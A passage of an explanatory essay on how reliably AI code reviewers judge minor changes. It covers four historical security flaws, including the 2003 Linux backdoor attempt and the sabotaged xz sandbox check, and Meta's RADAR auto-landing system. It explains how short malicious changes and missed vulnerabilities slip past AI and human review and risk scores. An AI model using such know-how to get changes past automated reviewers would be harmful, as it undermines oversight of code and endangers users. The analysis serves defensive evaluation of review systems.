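# How reliably AI code reviewers judge which code changes are minor, especially where security is at stake

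## What makes a code change minor

In code review, a second person reads a change to a program before it is added to the project's shared code. The reviewer looks for mistakes, departures from the project's conventions, and weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Review takes time, and teams have always spent less of it on some changes than on others. Companies now use AI models to help decide which changes need less review. Meta has a system that lands low-risk changes without human review, and the web-hosting company Vercel uses a model to classify proposed changes as high-risk or low-risk. Whether these systems classify changes well depends on what "low-risk" or "minor" means, and people use these words in several ways.

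### From diff to merge

A programmer begins by editing a private copy of the code. The *diff* is the set of lines that the edit adds and removes, shown without the rest of the program. Here is an invented one from an online shop, with a minus sign before the old line and a plus sign before the new one:

```
- if days_since_purchase < 30: allow_refund(order)
+ if days_since_purchase <= 30: allow_refund(order)
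```

The programmer then opens a *pull request*, which submits the diff for review with a title and a description. (GitLab calls this a "merge request", and Meta calls the change itself a "diff".) Colleagues comment on it, the programmer revises it, and automated tests run again. Once a reviewer approves the result, somebody *merges* it, which means adding it to the shared code.

Teams also rank incoming changes before anyone reads them closely. In the process that *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes, major bug fixes and critical code go first, and low-impact changes often wait. Calling a change minor therefore affects when it is reviewed. If a company merges low-risk changes automatically, the same judgement determines whether anyone reads the change at all, so a mistake can let a flaw through instead of only delaying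 the review.

An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or inside a larger system, that reads changes and responds to them. It can act at any point on this path. Its mildest response is a comment, which it can make before the pull request exists. Addy Osmani, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Qing Wang report that on the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model Claude has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before a colleague looks at them (the programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage). An AI reviewer can also grade a change with a label that determines who reads it next. It can give a *verdict*, approving or blocking the change, and it can carry out the merge.

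If a low grade lets a code change skip human review, a reviewer that can assign that grade can, in effect, approve the change.

### Few lines, same behaviour, little harm

Calling a code change minor can mean that it has few lines, that it leaves the program's behavior unchanged, or that it would do little harm if it turned out to be wrong. Programmers call a change meant to leave behavior unchanged a *refactor*.

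The number of lines changed is a poor guide to how much a change affects behaviour. The refund change above adds a single character, and a customer on day 30 now gets the money back. Renaming `allow_refund` to `issue_refund` throughout the program might touch 140 files without changing what the program does.

The size of a code change is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Suppose an online shop's sign-up page gives every new account the role "customer", and someone changes that one word to "staff". Anyone who signs up can then open other people's orders. Adding two thousand lines of help text, by contrast, is unlikely to hurt anyone.

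A change can be minor because it leaves the program's behaviour the same or because it can do little harm, and these two senses are easy to confuse. A programmer might rewrite the function that checks passwords purely to make it more readable. If the rewrite is correct, the program behaves as before and the change is minor in the first sense, but a mistake in one branch could let strangers log in. Turning the checkout button from blue to green, by contrast, changes the program's behaviour but harms nobody.

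Whether a change can be merged without a human reading it should depend on the harm it could do. Osmani, Lunt and Wang make much the same point in a passage that Willison quotes, where they regard whether a human read the code as an imprecise proxy for "what could go wrong with this change". Line counts and claims of unchanged behaviour are also proxies, and people use them because they are easy to obtain. A script can count lines, and the author of the change has often written "refactor" in the title.

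These proxies are of some use, because a short change has fewer places for mistakes and a refactor that preserves behaviour adds no new vulnerability. But the title is only the author's claim that a change preserves behaviour. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how AI reviewers handle pull requests that contain security flaws. It treats the title, the description and every comment and test in the pull request as untrusted, because a comment may describe a security check that does not exist, and a test may rest on the same false assumption. The rule is there because of outsiders, stolen accounts and code written by AI models, and does not assume that most contributors are malicious.

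### Grading by subject and grading by fault

An AI reviewer can grade a change by its subject or by whether it has a fault. Grading by subject means checking whether the change touches login, payments, permissions or another part of the program where mistakes have serious consequences. Grading by fault means checking whether the change contains a flaw. For security, that flaw is a *vulnerability*, something that lets a person do what the program should prevent.

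The two methods can disagree about the same change. A spelling correction to a comment in the login code contains no fault, but it is high-risk by subject, at least for a crude grader that goes by file names. Risk can be treated as the chance that a change is flawed multiplied by the harm if it is. Grading by subject mostly estimates the harm, and grading by fault estimates the chance.

To grade a change by subject, a reviewer needs to know which parts of the program are sensitive and whether the change affects them. The file names and changed lines are often enough to tell, and for many projects a written list of sensitive folders would identify many of these changes without any AI. The method fails when neither the file names nor the changed lines show that the code is sensitive.

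Grading by fault requires much more information. The reviewer has to know what the program is supposed to prevent, whether an attacker controls the data, whether that data can reach a sensitive operation, and whether other code stops it on the way. In the shop example, the diff shows a call to `allow_refund` but not whether that function checks that the person requesting the refund bought the goods.

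Chen and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. A pull request to an automation platform let the user's own software supply an identifier for a saved run. Code that the pull request didn't change looked up the saved state by that identifier without checking that it belonged to the current project. Together, these let a user of one project reach data from another. Someone reading only the diff would see the program accept an identifier, which is routine. A grader that judges changes by subject might well have passed it too, since resuming a saved run doesn't obviously involve permissions.

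They sort flaws by how far a reviewer must look for the evidence:

- in the changed lines alone;
- in unchanged parts of the same files;
- in other files that the change connects to directly, for instance through a function call;
- in other files with no such connection, which matter only because they do a similar job.

The last of these matters when a check is missing, because the reviewer has no line of code to point to. To show that the check should be there, the reviewer may have to find another function that performs the same sensitive operation and includes the check.

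Evidence of a vulnerability can lie outside the diff. Chen and colleagues confirmed twelve previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used projects. The changed lines held enough evidence for seven of them, one needed the rest of a changed file, and four needed other files. Their own tool found all twelve, so the proportions are skewed towards what it is good at finding. Even so, a reviewer that sees only the files in the pull request would lack evidence for a third of these vulnerabilities, which is a large share.

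Whether a low grade can be trusted also depends on whether the reviewer grades by subject or by fault. A reviewer that grades by subject can rightly send a change to a human without knowing what is wrong with it. When a reviewer that grades by fault finds nothing, the change may be sound or the reviewer may have missed a flaw, and its output is the same either way. The tool that Chen and colleagues built, for example, blocks a change if it establishes a vulnerability, comments if it has only a weaker suspicion, and otherwise approves. It therefore approves a flawed change if it never suspects the flaw.

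### Two kinds of error

A *false low* is a risky change that the reviewer grades low-risk. A *false high* is a harmless change that the reviewer grades high-risk. Take 100 invented changes, ten of which contain one vulnerability each, and a reviewer that grades by fault:

| | Graded high-risk | Graded low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a vulnerability | 7 | 3 (false lows) | 10 |
| Harmless | 15 (false highs) | 75 | 90 |
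| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of real flaws that the reviewer finds. Here it is 7 out of 10, or 70%, provided that in each of those seven cases the reviewer found the actual flaw and did not raise the alarm over something else. (The reviewer's account of what is wrong and why is its *diagnosis*, and a correct verdict can come with a wrong one.)

The reviewer looks better on another measure from the same table. Of the 78 changes it graded low-risk, 75 (96%) were harmless. A company could truthfully report that 96% of the changes it merged based on the model's grades were fine, even though the model had missed three of the ten flawed changes. A reviewer that graded every change low-risk without reading any of them would score 90% on this measure, because 90 of the 100 changes were harmless. If only one change in a thousand had a flaw, it would score 99.9%. A success rate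 among merged changes therefore means little unless one also knows how many of the changes reviewed were dangerous.

The two errors also have different consequences. A false high takes up a few minutes of a colleague's reading time, which the company notices at once. A false low puts a vulnerability into the shared code with nobody assigned to look for it. The damage may come months later, and its extent depends partly on what an attacker chooses to do. A reviewer still should not grade almost everything high, because humans would then be reading everything again, and people who see one false alarm after another may stop reading carefully.

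A little arithmetic shows where the balance lies. Reading a change is worth the trouble when

*p × h × L > c*

where *p* is the chance that the change contains a flaw, *h* the chance that a human reader would catch it, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *c* the cost of the reading. Suppose that reading costs $30, that a human catches half of all flaws, and that a flaw in the payment code costs $50,000 on average. Then reading pays whenever more than about one change in 830 is flawed. In the table, 3 of the 78 low-graded changes are flawed, or one in 26, so merging such changes unread would be a bad bargain. Now suppose that the changes concern the help pages and a flaw costs $500. Reading pays only when more than one change in about eight is flawed, and the same reviewer, with the same error rate, is good enough. These figures are made up, and real losses are far harder to estimate. But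 they do suggest that no single error rate makes a reviewer safe to rely on for every part of a program.

### The volume of changes in 2026

People feel pressure to skip reading code changes because there are so many. The 2025 edition of *Octoverse*, the yearly activity report from GitHub, the largest platform for storing and sharing code, says developers merged 43.2 million pull requests there in an average month. A chart that GitHub (2026) published in the spring of 2026 peaked at 90 million, and GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* reports that the monthly figure had reached about 130 million by August. In *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, Rojas (2026) reports a total of 1.3 billion for the year to 30 September 2026, up from 402 million two years earlier.

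That comes to 3.5 million merged pull requests a day. Ten minutes of human reading for each would occupy some 73,000 people full-time, every day of the year. (Nobody ever proposed this, of course. Plenty of these changes presumably belong to one-person projects that never had a second reader.)

Much of the growth comes from coding agents, AI systems that write and edit code from a plain-language instruction. They drafted more than 40% of the pull requests that people and agents opened in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Rojas notes that GitHub regards this share as a minimum because it counts only the agents it can detect. The agents' pull requests are not especially small, since about 87% of them change more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest.

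These counts don't measure code quality, as EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points out, so they don't show whether the share of flawed changes has risen or fallen. But the workload is a problem even if that share hasn't changed. A team that receives three times as many changes with the same number of reviewers must give each change a third of the time or leave two thirds of them unread.

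## Four short changes that broke security

Changes about as small as the one-character refund example have let strangers guess secret keys and impersonate websites. Four cases are well documented. Debian and Apple appear to have broken their own security by accident, while somebody attacked Linux and the compression tool xz on purpose.

### Debian's missing randomness

Debian is a free operating system based on Linux, and its maintainers adapt other projects' programs to fit it. One of those is OpenSSL, a library that a great many programs rely on for encryption. In April 2006 a Debian user reported that OpenSSL set off warnings in Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, as Edge recounts in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (2008). The maintainer traced the warnings to two lines in the file that produces random numbers, and took both out of use:

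```
247  -  MD_Update(&m,buf,j);

467  -  MD_Update(&m,buf,j);   /* purify complains */
```

The two lines are identical apart from the comment, which refers to Purify, another memory checker. OpenSSL already had a switch to turn off line 467, so that line was evidently dispensable, and it was natural to assume the same of line 247. The removal looked like routine cleanup that would silence a false warning and, at worst, slightly reduce randomness.

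OpenSSL gathers unpredictable data in a pool and derives its random numbers from that pool. `MD_Update` mixes the contents of `buf` into the pool. As Cox explains in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (2008), line 467 is in the function that returns random numbers, where `buf` holds whatever happened to be in memory, so mixing it in does almost nothing. Line 247 is in the function that other code calls to add unpredictable data to the pool. Without that line, OpenSSL still counted the randomness it received but discarded all of it. Almost nothing still varied except the process ID, a number that the operating system gives each running program. The tool that makes keys for SSH, the usual way of logging in to a remote server, could therefore produce only 32,767 different keys of any given type and size. An attacker can generate that many in advance and try them all.

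The name of the function around line 247 reveals the harm, but neither removed line contains that name. The maintainer knew the code was unfamiliar and asked about it on OpenSSL's mailing list, quoting the lines but not the function names. Someone who appears to have been an OpenSSL developer answered, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." A reader later objected that this might have meant removing them only temporarily, for debugging, and Cox agreed that was possible. Cox doubts that a few more lines of context would have helped, because the code around the two calls looks so alike, but thinks a proper review by an OpenSSL developer would probably have caught the mistake.

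The flaw entered Debian in September 2006 and stayed for about twenty months. Debian's advisory of 13 May 2008, Weimer's *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, credits Luciano Bello with the discovery. According to a chat log that a reader posted under Cox's article, Bello needed many primes and noticed that some of them repeated. Ordinary testing would probably not have caught the flaw, because each run of the program produced numbers that looked random and the problem appeared only when somebody compared runs.

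### Apple's duplicated line

On 21 February 2014 Apple released a security update for iPhones without explaining much about it. The flaw was in the code that checks whether a website really is the one it claims to be, and it came down to one repeated line:

```
  if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.update(&hashCtx, &signedParams)) != 0)
      goto fail;
+     goto fail;
```

The plus sign marks the extra line in Apple's published code. The change that introduced it may well have contained other edits.

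`goto fail` makes the program jump to the later line labelled `fail`. In the programming language C, an `if` without braces applies only to the next statement. The program therefore runs the upper `goto` only after an error, but runs the lower one whenever it reaches it, regardless of indentation.

The duplicate jump to `fail` skips the signature check that should come next. The code at that label only frees memory and returns `err`, which is zero at this point, meaning no error, so the function reports success whatever the signature was. Even a reader who notices the duplicate might think it harmless, because jumping to "fail" sounds like refusing the connection. The lines that reveal the harm are unchanged and appear some way below the duplicate in the same function.

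The signature matters because a website's certificate is public, so anyone can copy it. A site proves the certificate is its own by signing with a private key that only it holds. An attacker who intercepted the traffic could show an iPhone a bank's genuine certificate and sign with any other key, or not sign at all. Adam Langley, a programmer on the Chromium browser, demonstrates this in ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014). Affected devices loaded his test site, which sent the right certificates but signed with the wrong key.

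Langley believes the duplicate was a slip in somebody's text editor. Two common compilers gave no warning about the unreachable code, even with the "all warnings" option on, although one of them had a suitable warning which that option didn't include. Langley thought a test could have caught the flaw but would have been hard to write, because it would have needed a separate implementation of the whole protocol that could send deliberately invalid messages. Bland, in *Finding More Than One Worm in the Apple*, disagrees and argues that programmers could have rearranged the code so that a small test would do. Nobody had written either kind of test by the time the flaw was fixed, seventeen months after it first shipped in September 2012. It is unclear how Apple learned of the flaw.

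### Linux's missing equals sign

In 2003 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, kept their master copy in a system called BitKeeper. Some of them disliked BitKeeper, so there was also a duplicate in an older system, CVS. On 4 November somebody added two lines to the duplicate:

```
+ if ((options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) && (current->uid = 0))
+         retval = -EINVAL;
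```

They appear to reject a forbidden combination of options by returning an "invalid argument" error. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* notes that even an expert reading casually would take them for error checking. But in C, `==` compares two values and `=` assigns one, so the code sets the current user's number to 0 instead of checking whether it is 0. On Linux, user 0 is the administrator, with power over the whole machine. Any program that requested this odd combination of options would have gained that power. The error on the second line is never returned, because C treats an assignment of zero as false.

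A reader who knows what user 0 is can work all of this out from the changed lines, but Larry McVoy, whose company ran BitKeeper, missed it even though he suspected a break-in. In *BK2CVS problem*, McVoy (2003) reported his suspicion, then posted the two lines to the kernel mailing list when somebody asked to see them. Ten minutes later another developer replied that they looked odd, and within half an hour a third pointed out that they would grant administrator rights. McVoy then admitted that he had overlooked the single `=`.

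The change was discovered through its history. In a later message, McVoy described a routine that copied the kernel from BitKeeper to CVS, compared the copy with the original every night and sent an email if they differed. The intruder's edit existed only in the CVS copy, and its log entry lacked the usual pointer to an approved change. McVoy's company corrected the file within a day.

The log attributed the edit to a well-known kernel developer, who denied making it, and nobody has identified the culprit. Princeton CITP treats the edit as definitely an attack. The break-in and the lack of any sensible purpose for the check as written are better evidence for this than the extra parentheses around `current->uid = 0`, which people also cite. Szepe (2003), replying in the same thread, noted that the parentheses stop the compiler from warning about a suspicious assignment. They do, but C requires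 them in that position anyway.

Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, said the change could not have reached an official release, because the people whose work went in through BitKeeper didn't use the CVS copy. But McVoy thought a CVS user might unknowingly have sent it in as part of a larger patch.

### The dot in xz

Linux systems widely use xz to compress files. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for more than two years and became a maintainer, according to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). On 26 February 2024, Jia Tan wrote a change with a title that began "Build: Fix Linux Landlock feature test", as quoted in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Velvindron, 2024).

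Landlock lets a program give up access it doesn't need, so that an attacker who takes over the program can do less with it. Security engineers call such a restriction a sandbox. When somebody builds xz from source, a script first tries to compile a tiny test program that uses Landlock. If that works, the script includes the sandbox. The new test program contained these lines:

```
+        #include <sys/syscall.h>
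+        #include <sys/prctl.h>
+.
+        void my_sandbox(void)
```

The dot on the third line isn't valid C, so the test program fails to compile on every machine and the script always treats Landlock as unavailable. A contributor to the Sourceware mailing list pointed out that this works so well because "cannot compile" is an acceptable result for such a test, since some machines do lack the feature. The build then silently goes ahead without a sandbox unless the person building xz has explicitly required one (sjw, 2024). A reviewer has to know how the script treats a failed test to see the harm.

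The dot was part of a longer diff that added 22 lines to the build file and removed three. All but one of the new lines were plausible. Lasse Collin, the project's original author, may have read the diff and missed the dot. The *Timeline* notes that the record lists Collin as the person who merged it, but that someone could have forged his name. Collin's later commit-by-commit review, on the project's website Tukaani, reports no signs of such a forgery.

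On its own, the dot could pass for a typo, but Jia Tan also built and signed the two xz releases that contained a far more serious backdoor, which could give an attacker control of a server through its SSH login service. Collin's patch (2024), titled "Fix sabotaged Landlock sandbox check", removed the dot on 30 March. The practical damage was small because the dot affected only release 5.6.1, and only when people built it with the build tool CMake, which sjw didn't know of any Linux distribution using. The dot also weakened the xz command rather than the library that held the main backdoor, so why Jia Tan added it remains unclear.

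Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH was using more processor time than normal and traced this to the main backdoor, according to Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*. Once the backdoor was public, people went through Jia Tan's other changes and spotted the dot. Collin fixed it about nine hours after sjw's message. Reading diffs could not have exposed the whole main backdoor, because the code that triggered it was only in the release files, not in the shared repository, according to Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024).

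### What a reviewer had to go on

There is no record of a reviewer catching any of these four changes before it went in, and the Linux intruder avoided review altogether. People found one change because of repeated primes, another through a nightly comparison of copies, and the dot only because its author was already under suspicion.

A reviewer that grades changes by subject could easily have flagged two of the four. The Debian change was to a file called `crypto/rand/md_rand.c`, and the Apple line is in a function called `SSLVerifySignedServerKeyExchange`. Either name is reason enough to send the change to a specialist. The Linux file, `kernel/exit.c`, is sensitive only because all kernel code is. The xz dot was in `CMakeLists.txt`, a name that suggests routine build configuration, though the word "sandbox" appeared nearby.

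### How often short changes go wrong

These four disasters reveal little about the risk of an ordinary short change, because harmless changes rarely get written about. Ranjith Purushothaman and Dewayne Perry set out to measure that risk after hearing a well-known figure in the industry claim that half of all one-line changes are wrong. *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes* (2005) reports their study, and an earlier version, *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, describes its design.

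The researchers used the records of one part of 5ESS, the software of a large telephone switch. That part had nearly 2 million lines of code, and programmers had worked through 31,884 requests to change it. The researchers combined all the edits made to a file for the same request into one change record, which gave 72,258 records. They counted a change as faulty if a later bug fix altered the same lines.

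| Change to a file | Share that introduced a fault |
|---|---|
| One line, any kind | under 4% |
| One line inserted | about 2% |
| One line modified | nearly 5% |
| More than 500 lines | nearly 50% |

So the claim of 50% was far too high for one-line changes, at least on a project with regular code inspections. Nearly a tenth of all changes were one-liners. Multiplying that by the share of one-liners that were faulty gives fewer than four faulty one-liners per thousand changes, or at most about 290 in the whole data set.

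Purushothaman and Perry looked only for faults in the changed lines themselves, so their count could miss a change that broke something elsewhere in the program. Their result for deletions is somewhat doubtful too. They report that deleting up to ten lines caused no faults, yet the Debian patch caused one by deleting two. Their method may partly explain this result, because it identified faults by later fixes to the changed lines, and a fix can hardly alter a line that no longer exists. They also counted faults of every kind, most of which presumably had nothing to do with security.

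Other researchers work backwards from vulnerabilities. In *When a Patch Goes Bad*, Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues (2013) traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache HTTP Server, a widely used web server, to the commits (recorded changes) that contributed to them. This method keeps to flaws that matter for security, but it doesn't measure how risky short commits are, because the share of vulnerabilities that come from short commits also depends on how common those commits are. In *The dominance of small code contributions*, Riehle found that one line was the most common size in a sample of more than 8 million open-source commits, at over 12% of the total. If one-line commits were only a quarter as likely as the average commit to contain a vulnerability, they would still account for about 3% of all vulnerabilities.

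### Safer on average, and sometimes disastrous

The fault rate in the 5ESS data rises with length, but much more slowly than the number of lines. If every changed line carried an independent 4% risk, a 500-line change would be practically certain to contain a fault, but only about half of them did. Short changes therefore carried more risk per line. Length is also a poor guide to what an AI reviewer will catch. In a test on 265 real changes that introduced vulnerabilities, recall was only weakly linked to the size of the change.

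More importantly, these percentages count every fault equally, however much damage it does. Suppose, much as in the earlier invented example, that a flaw in payment code loses $50,000 and one in the help pages loses $500. A one-line change to the payment code, with a 4% chance of a fault, has an expected loss of $2,000. A change of more than 500 lines to the help pages, with a 50% chance, has an expected loss of $250. The short change is over twelve times less likely to contain a fault, but its expected loss is eight times as large. Such cases are common in security code, because a whole system's protection can depend on one comparison or function call, which a short change can break.

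The averages also come from people who were trying to write correct code. An attacker can choose the size of a change, and will send a short one if the project is known to approve short changes with little scrutiny.

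## Meta's system for landing low-risk changes without human review

In November 2022, Meta wrote that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception" (Meta, 2022). The company has since dropped that rule. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that checks changes automatically and merges, or "lands" in Meta's terminology, some of them without human review.

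Meta built the system because of reviewers' growing workload. Over a year, the average change that a person landed roughly doubled in length, and each developer produced 51% more changes a month. Together, these figures suggest about three times as much code per developer. Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of the increase in the number of changes to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within a day fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

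### Which changes qualify

RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. It is most lenient with *codemods*, scripts that make the same mechanical edit in many places, such as replacing an old function call with a new one. If the script follows fixed rules, engineers vet it once, and its changes then skip both the risk score and the language model's review. If a language model writes the edits, they can vary from place to place, so each change has to pass both checks.

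RACER, Meta's AI agent for routine upkeep, must meet more conditions. It works from *runbooks*, prepared prompts for one kind of job each, such as deleting code that never runs. A runbook qualifies only if its changes over the previous 60 days caused no production incidents (faults serious enough for Meta to investigate formally). It also needs few reverts, few rejections by human reviewers, and enough landed changes to make those figures meaningful. Daily limits range from 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code. It also bars runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", because it doesn't want an agent altering the test machinery unsupervised.

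For a change written by a person, RADAR checks the author's job and experience. Software engineers and data scientists qualify, as does anyone who has committed more than ten changes in the past year, but interns must have worked at Meta for 60 days. The author must also belong to an on-call rota, so that somebody is responsible if the change breaks something.

RADAR excludes open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act (an American law on company accounts) and code for which Meta requires additional reviews. Changes written by people must also avoid certain phrases and file names. These rules grade changes by subject. Adams and colleagues do not list login, encryption or permissions code among the exclusions, though the rule about additional reviews may well cover some of it.

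### The Diff Risk Score

Most changes that qualify then get a Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Meta used to freeze parts of its code around holidays and major events, and it developed the score to identify changes that were safe enough to land anyway. Meta (2025) reports that over 10,000 such changes landed during one event in 2024, with minimal impact on its services. But people still reviewed changes then, and the score only affected when a change could land, whereas in RADAR it helps determine whether anyone reads the change.

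Before Meta had a risk score, its experts listed the file paths they considered most important. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) checked that approach against past changes. The list would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of incidents, only about 1.4 times what a random selection of the same size would catch. A statistical model that held back equally many changes would have caught 60.8%. At Meta, then, a list of important file paths was a rather poor guide to incidents. Such a list might do better for security alone, since most of those incidents were presumably outages.

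The later version of the score uses a language model. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) further trained a model from Meta's Llama family on examples from 855,282 past changes, 1,981 of which had caused incidents. Given a change's title, its changed lines and the tests its author had run, the model was trained to output 1 if the change had caused an incident and 0 if it had not. A new change's score is the probability the model assigns to 1.

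Meta's labels are unusually good because the company investigates each incident and records the change that triggered it. Most researchers, including Purushothaman and Perry, have to infer the faulty change from later bug fixes.

RADAR uses the score as a percentile. P5 means that only the 5% of changes with the lowest scores can pass, so a lower number is stricter. Parts of Meta can set their own thresholds, but Adams and colleagues describe these as typical:

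| Who or what wrote the change | Threshold | Changes that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| A person | P5 | The safest 5% |
| Most AI sources | P20 | The safest 20% |
| An AI runbook that Meta has put on an allowlist | P50 | The safest 50% |
| A codemod with fixed rules | None | All |

A person probably faces a stricter limit than an AI agent because an allowlisted runbook does one narrow job and has a record of doing it safely, while a person's change could do anything. Adams and colleagues are inconsistent about one part of Meta, which they call OrgA. In one passage, its AI-written changes are held to a threshold of P50 or P20. In another, the threshold is so loose that the score effectively has no effect on those changes, and the language-model reviewer decides whether they land.

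Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 20 changes in 10,000 would cause an incident, the score would flag 1,000 changes, including 12 of the 20. The other 9,000 would contain the remaining 8, or one in 1,125, compared with one in 500 overall. An unflagged change would therefore carry about 0.44 times the average risk, but two fifths of the incidents would still come from unflagged changes.

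The best model that Abreu and colleagues tested was less accurate than this. Flagging 10% of changes caught 42.3% of incidents, so the other 90% carried about 0.64 times the average risk. RADAR accepts far fewer than 90% of changes, though, and the figures are better at a P50 threshold. The riskier half of changes contained 88.5% of incidents, leaving 11.5% in the safer half, where a change carried 0.23 times the average risk.

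A percentile is a relative standard. If Meta recalculates the P50 cutoff as new changes come in, half of them will always fall within it, even if AI agents start writing code that is twice as risky.

### The language-model reviewer

The score is a single number without a reason for approving a change, so RADAR also uses an AI reviewer called Automated Code Review. This reviewer reads the changed code and compares it with two lists.

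The safe signals include:

- refactoring that leaves behaviour unchanged, and removal of dead code;
- formatting, comments, documentation and tidier imports;
- added tests, added logging and extra defensive checks;
- updates to static resources.

The risk signals include bugs, performance problems, large structural changes and high estimated review effort. They also include vulnerabilities such as exposed passwords, login bypasses and SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query.

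A single risk signal sends the change to a human. Otherwise, the reviewer accepts the change if every part of it fits a safe category and the model rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. The reliability of that threshold depends on how well the model assesses itself. Adams and colleagues also write that the reviewer judges whether changes to the program's behavior are correct and low-risk enough to skip human review, so the safe categories may be looser than they sound.

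Most of the safe signals describe changes that don't affect behaviour, while most of the risk signals describe faults. If the reviewer misses a vulnerability, the change containing it may therefore look like one of the safe kinds. Debian's two deleted lines, for instance, could easily have passed for the removal of dead code. The exclusions or the risk score might have stopped that change, but the signal lists probably wouldn't have.

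Adams and colleagues call the last stage deterministic validation. They don't explain the term, but it suggests fixed checks that involve no model, presumably mainly the automated tests. An AI-written change that passes everything then waits for a set period and lands unless a human rejects it in that time.

Changes written by people go through two steps. A change that passes *RADAR Verification* can land at once, but a colleague has to review it afterwards. If it also meets the stricter criteria of *RADAR Approval*, it needs no human review. The author can always choose to wait for a human reviewer instead.

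### A fiftieth of the incidents

By the time Adams and colleagues wrote, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. At its busiest it reviewed about 25,000 in a day. The changes it landed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

Statistical tests show that these ratios are very unlikely to be due to chance, but Meta chose the changes because they looked safe. In the 2023 data that Abreu and colleagues used to test their model, changes in the safer half caused incidents at about an eighth of the rate of those in the riskier half. People reviewed both halves, so RADAR's AI reviewer didn't cause that difference. RADAR is much more selective. Changes written by people must be in the safest 5%, runbooks must have a clean record, and RADAR excludes some sensitive code. Many of the remaining changes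 delete unused code or tidy up. Adams and colleagues call the changes that RADAR reviews "qualitatively different from the typical human-reviewed diff".

Judging whether skipping human review is safe requires knowing how the same changes would have fared with a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR's changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate for other changes. They don't give the number of incidents, but the 2023 data allow a rough guess. In that data, 305 of 181,052 changes caused an incident, or about one in 600. A fiftieth of that rate is one in 30,000, which would mean some 18 incidents among RADAR's 535,290 changes. If human reviewers would have prevented half of those, skipping review would have doubled the number of incidents among these changes. The published ratio is equally compatible with that and with human review preventing none of the 18.

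The gap between the two ratios is also weak evidence of selection. Meta trained its risk score to predict incidents, not reverts, so choosing changes by that score should lower the incident rate more than the revert rate, which is what happened. But a good AI reviewer might also produce this gap by catching serious faults more reliably than trivial ones.

A smaller problem is that Adams and colleagues give both rates as a share of all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% that it did not land. If all the reverts and incidents came from changes that RADAR landed, the rates for those changes would be about 1.6 times as high but still low, at roughly half the usual revert rate and a thirty-first of the usual incident rate.

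Meta also relaxed a threshold from P25 to P50 during the rollout, and Adams and colleagues conclude that this let more changes through without making the system less safe. They report that RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes, but they don't give the earlier figure or separate incident rates for before and after the switch. They repeat only the overall ratios of a third and a fiftieth, so readers can't tell whether the incident rate rose after the threshold changed.

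They acknowledge much of this. They call the comparison observational, since Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, and warn that the rules and the mix of eligible changes shifted during the rollout and that other companies may have weaker tests or less gradual releases. They add that engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, or revert a harmless change as a precaution.

A randomized experiment could give stronger evidence than these ratios, and Meta has already run one on code review. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues randomly divided 15,794 of the company's riskiest changes between ordinary review and review with an extra recommended reviewer. The extra reviewer led authors to abandon 13% more changes, while the time from submission to landing rose by only 0.45%. Meta could test RADAR in a similar way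 by sending human reviewers a random sample of the changes RADAR is about to land. Incidents are so rare that comparing their rates might take hundreds of thousands of changes, but a much smaller sample would show how often a human reviewer finds a serious fault in a change that RADAR would have landed.

### Would a human have caught them?

The most direct evidence on the value of human review is in a footnote, where Adams and colleagues report that experts examined all the incidents and that none "were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". They probably mean that a human reviewer *would* not have detected the faults, since the literal meaning, that no human reviewer did detect them, is bound to be true of changes that no human read.

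If so, the finding counts in RADAR's favour. Hindsight usually makes a fault look more obvious than it was, which might lead experts to overstate what a reviewer would have caught, but they still found no such case. However, Adams and colleagues don't explain how the experts reached their verdicts or whether they worked independently of the team that built RADAR. There may also have been few incidents, and the experts could only examine faults that had already come to light.

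That last limit matters most for security. Meta counts security problems as incidents, according to Abreu and colleagues, but somebody has to notice a problem before anyone can declare an incident. The Debian flaw went unnoticed for about twenty months and Apple's for seventeen. During that time, a table like Meta's would have counted both changes as successes. Reverts have the same weakness, because people rarely undo a change that seems to work. Adams and colleagues do not report how many of RADAR's incidents involved security, so we can learn very little from their results about how many vulnerabilities it has let through.

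Undiscovered vulnerabilities also distort the risk score, because the changes that introduced them are labeled 0 in the training data, the same as harmless changes. Deleting a permission check, for example, seldom crashes a service and often has no visible effect. If few such deletions have led to recorded incidents, training gives the model little basis for scoring them as risky.

### Faster by how much?

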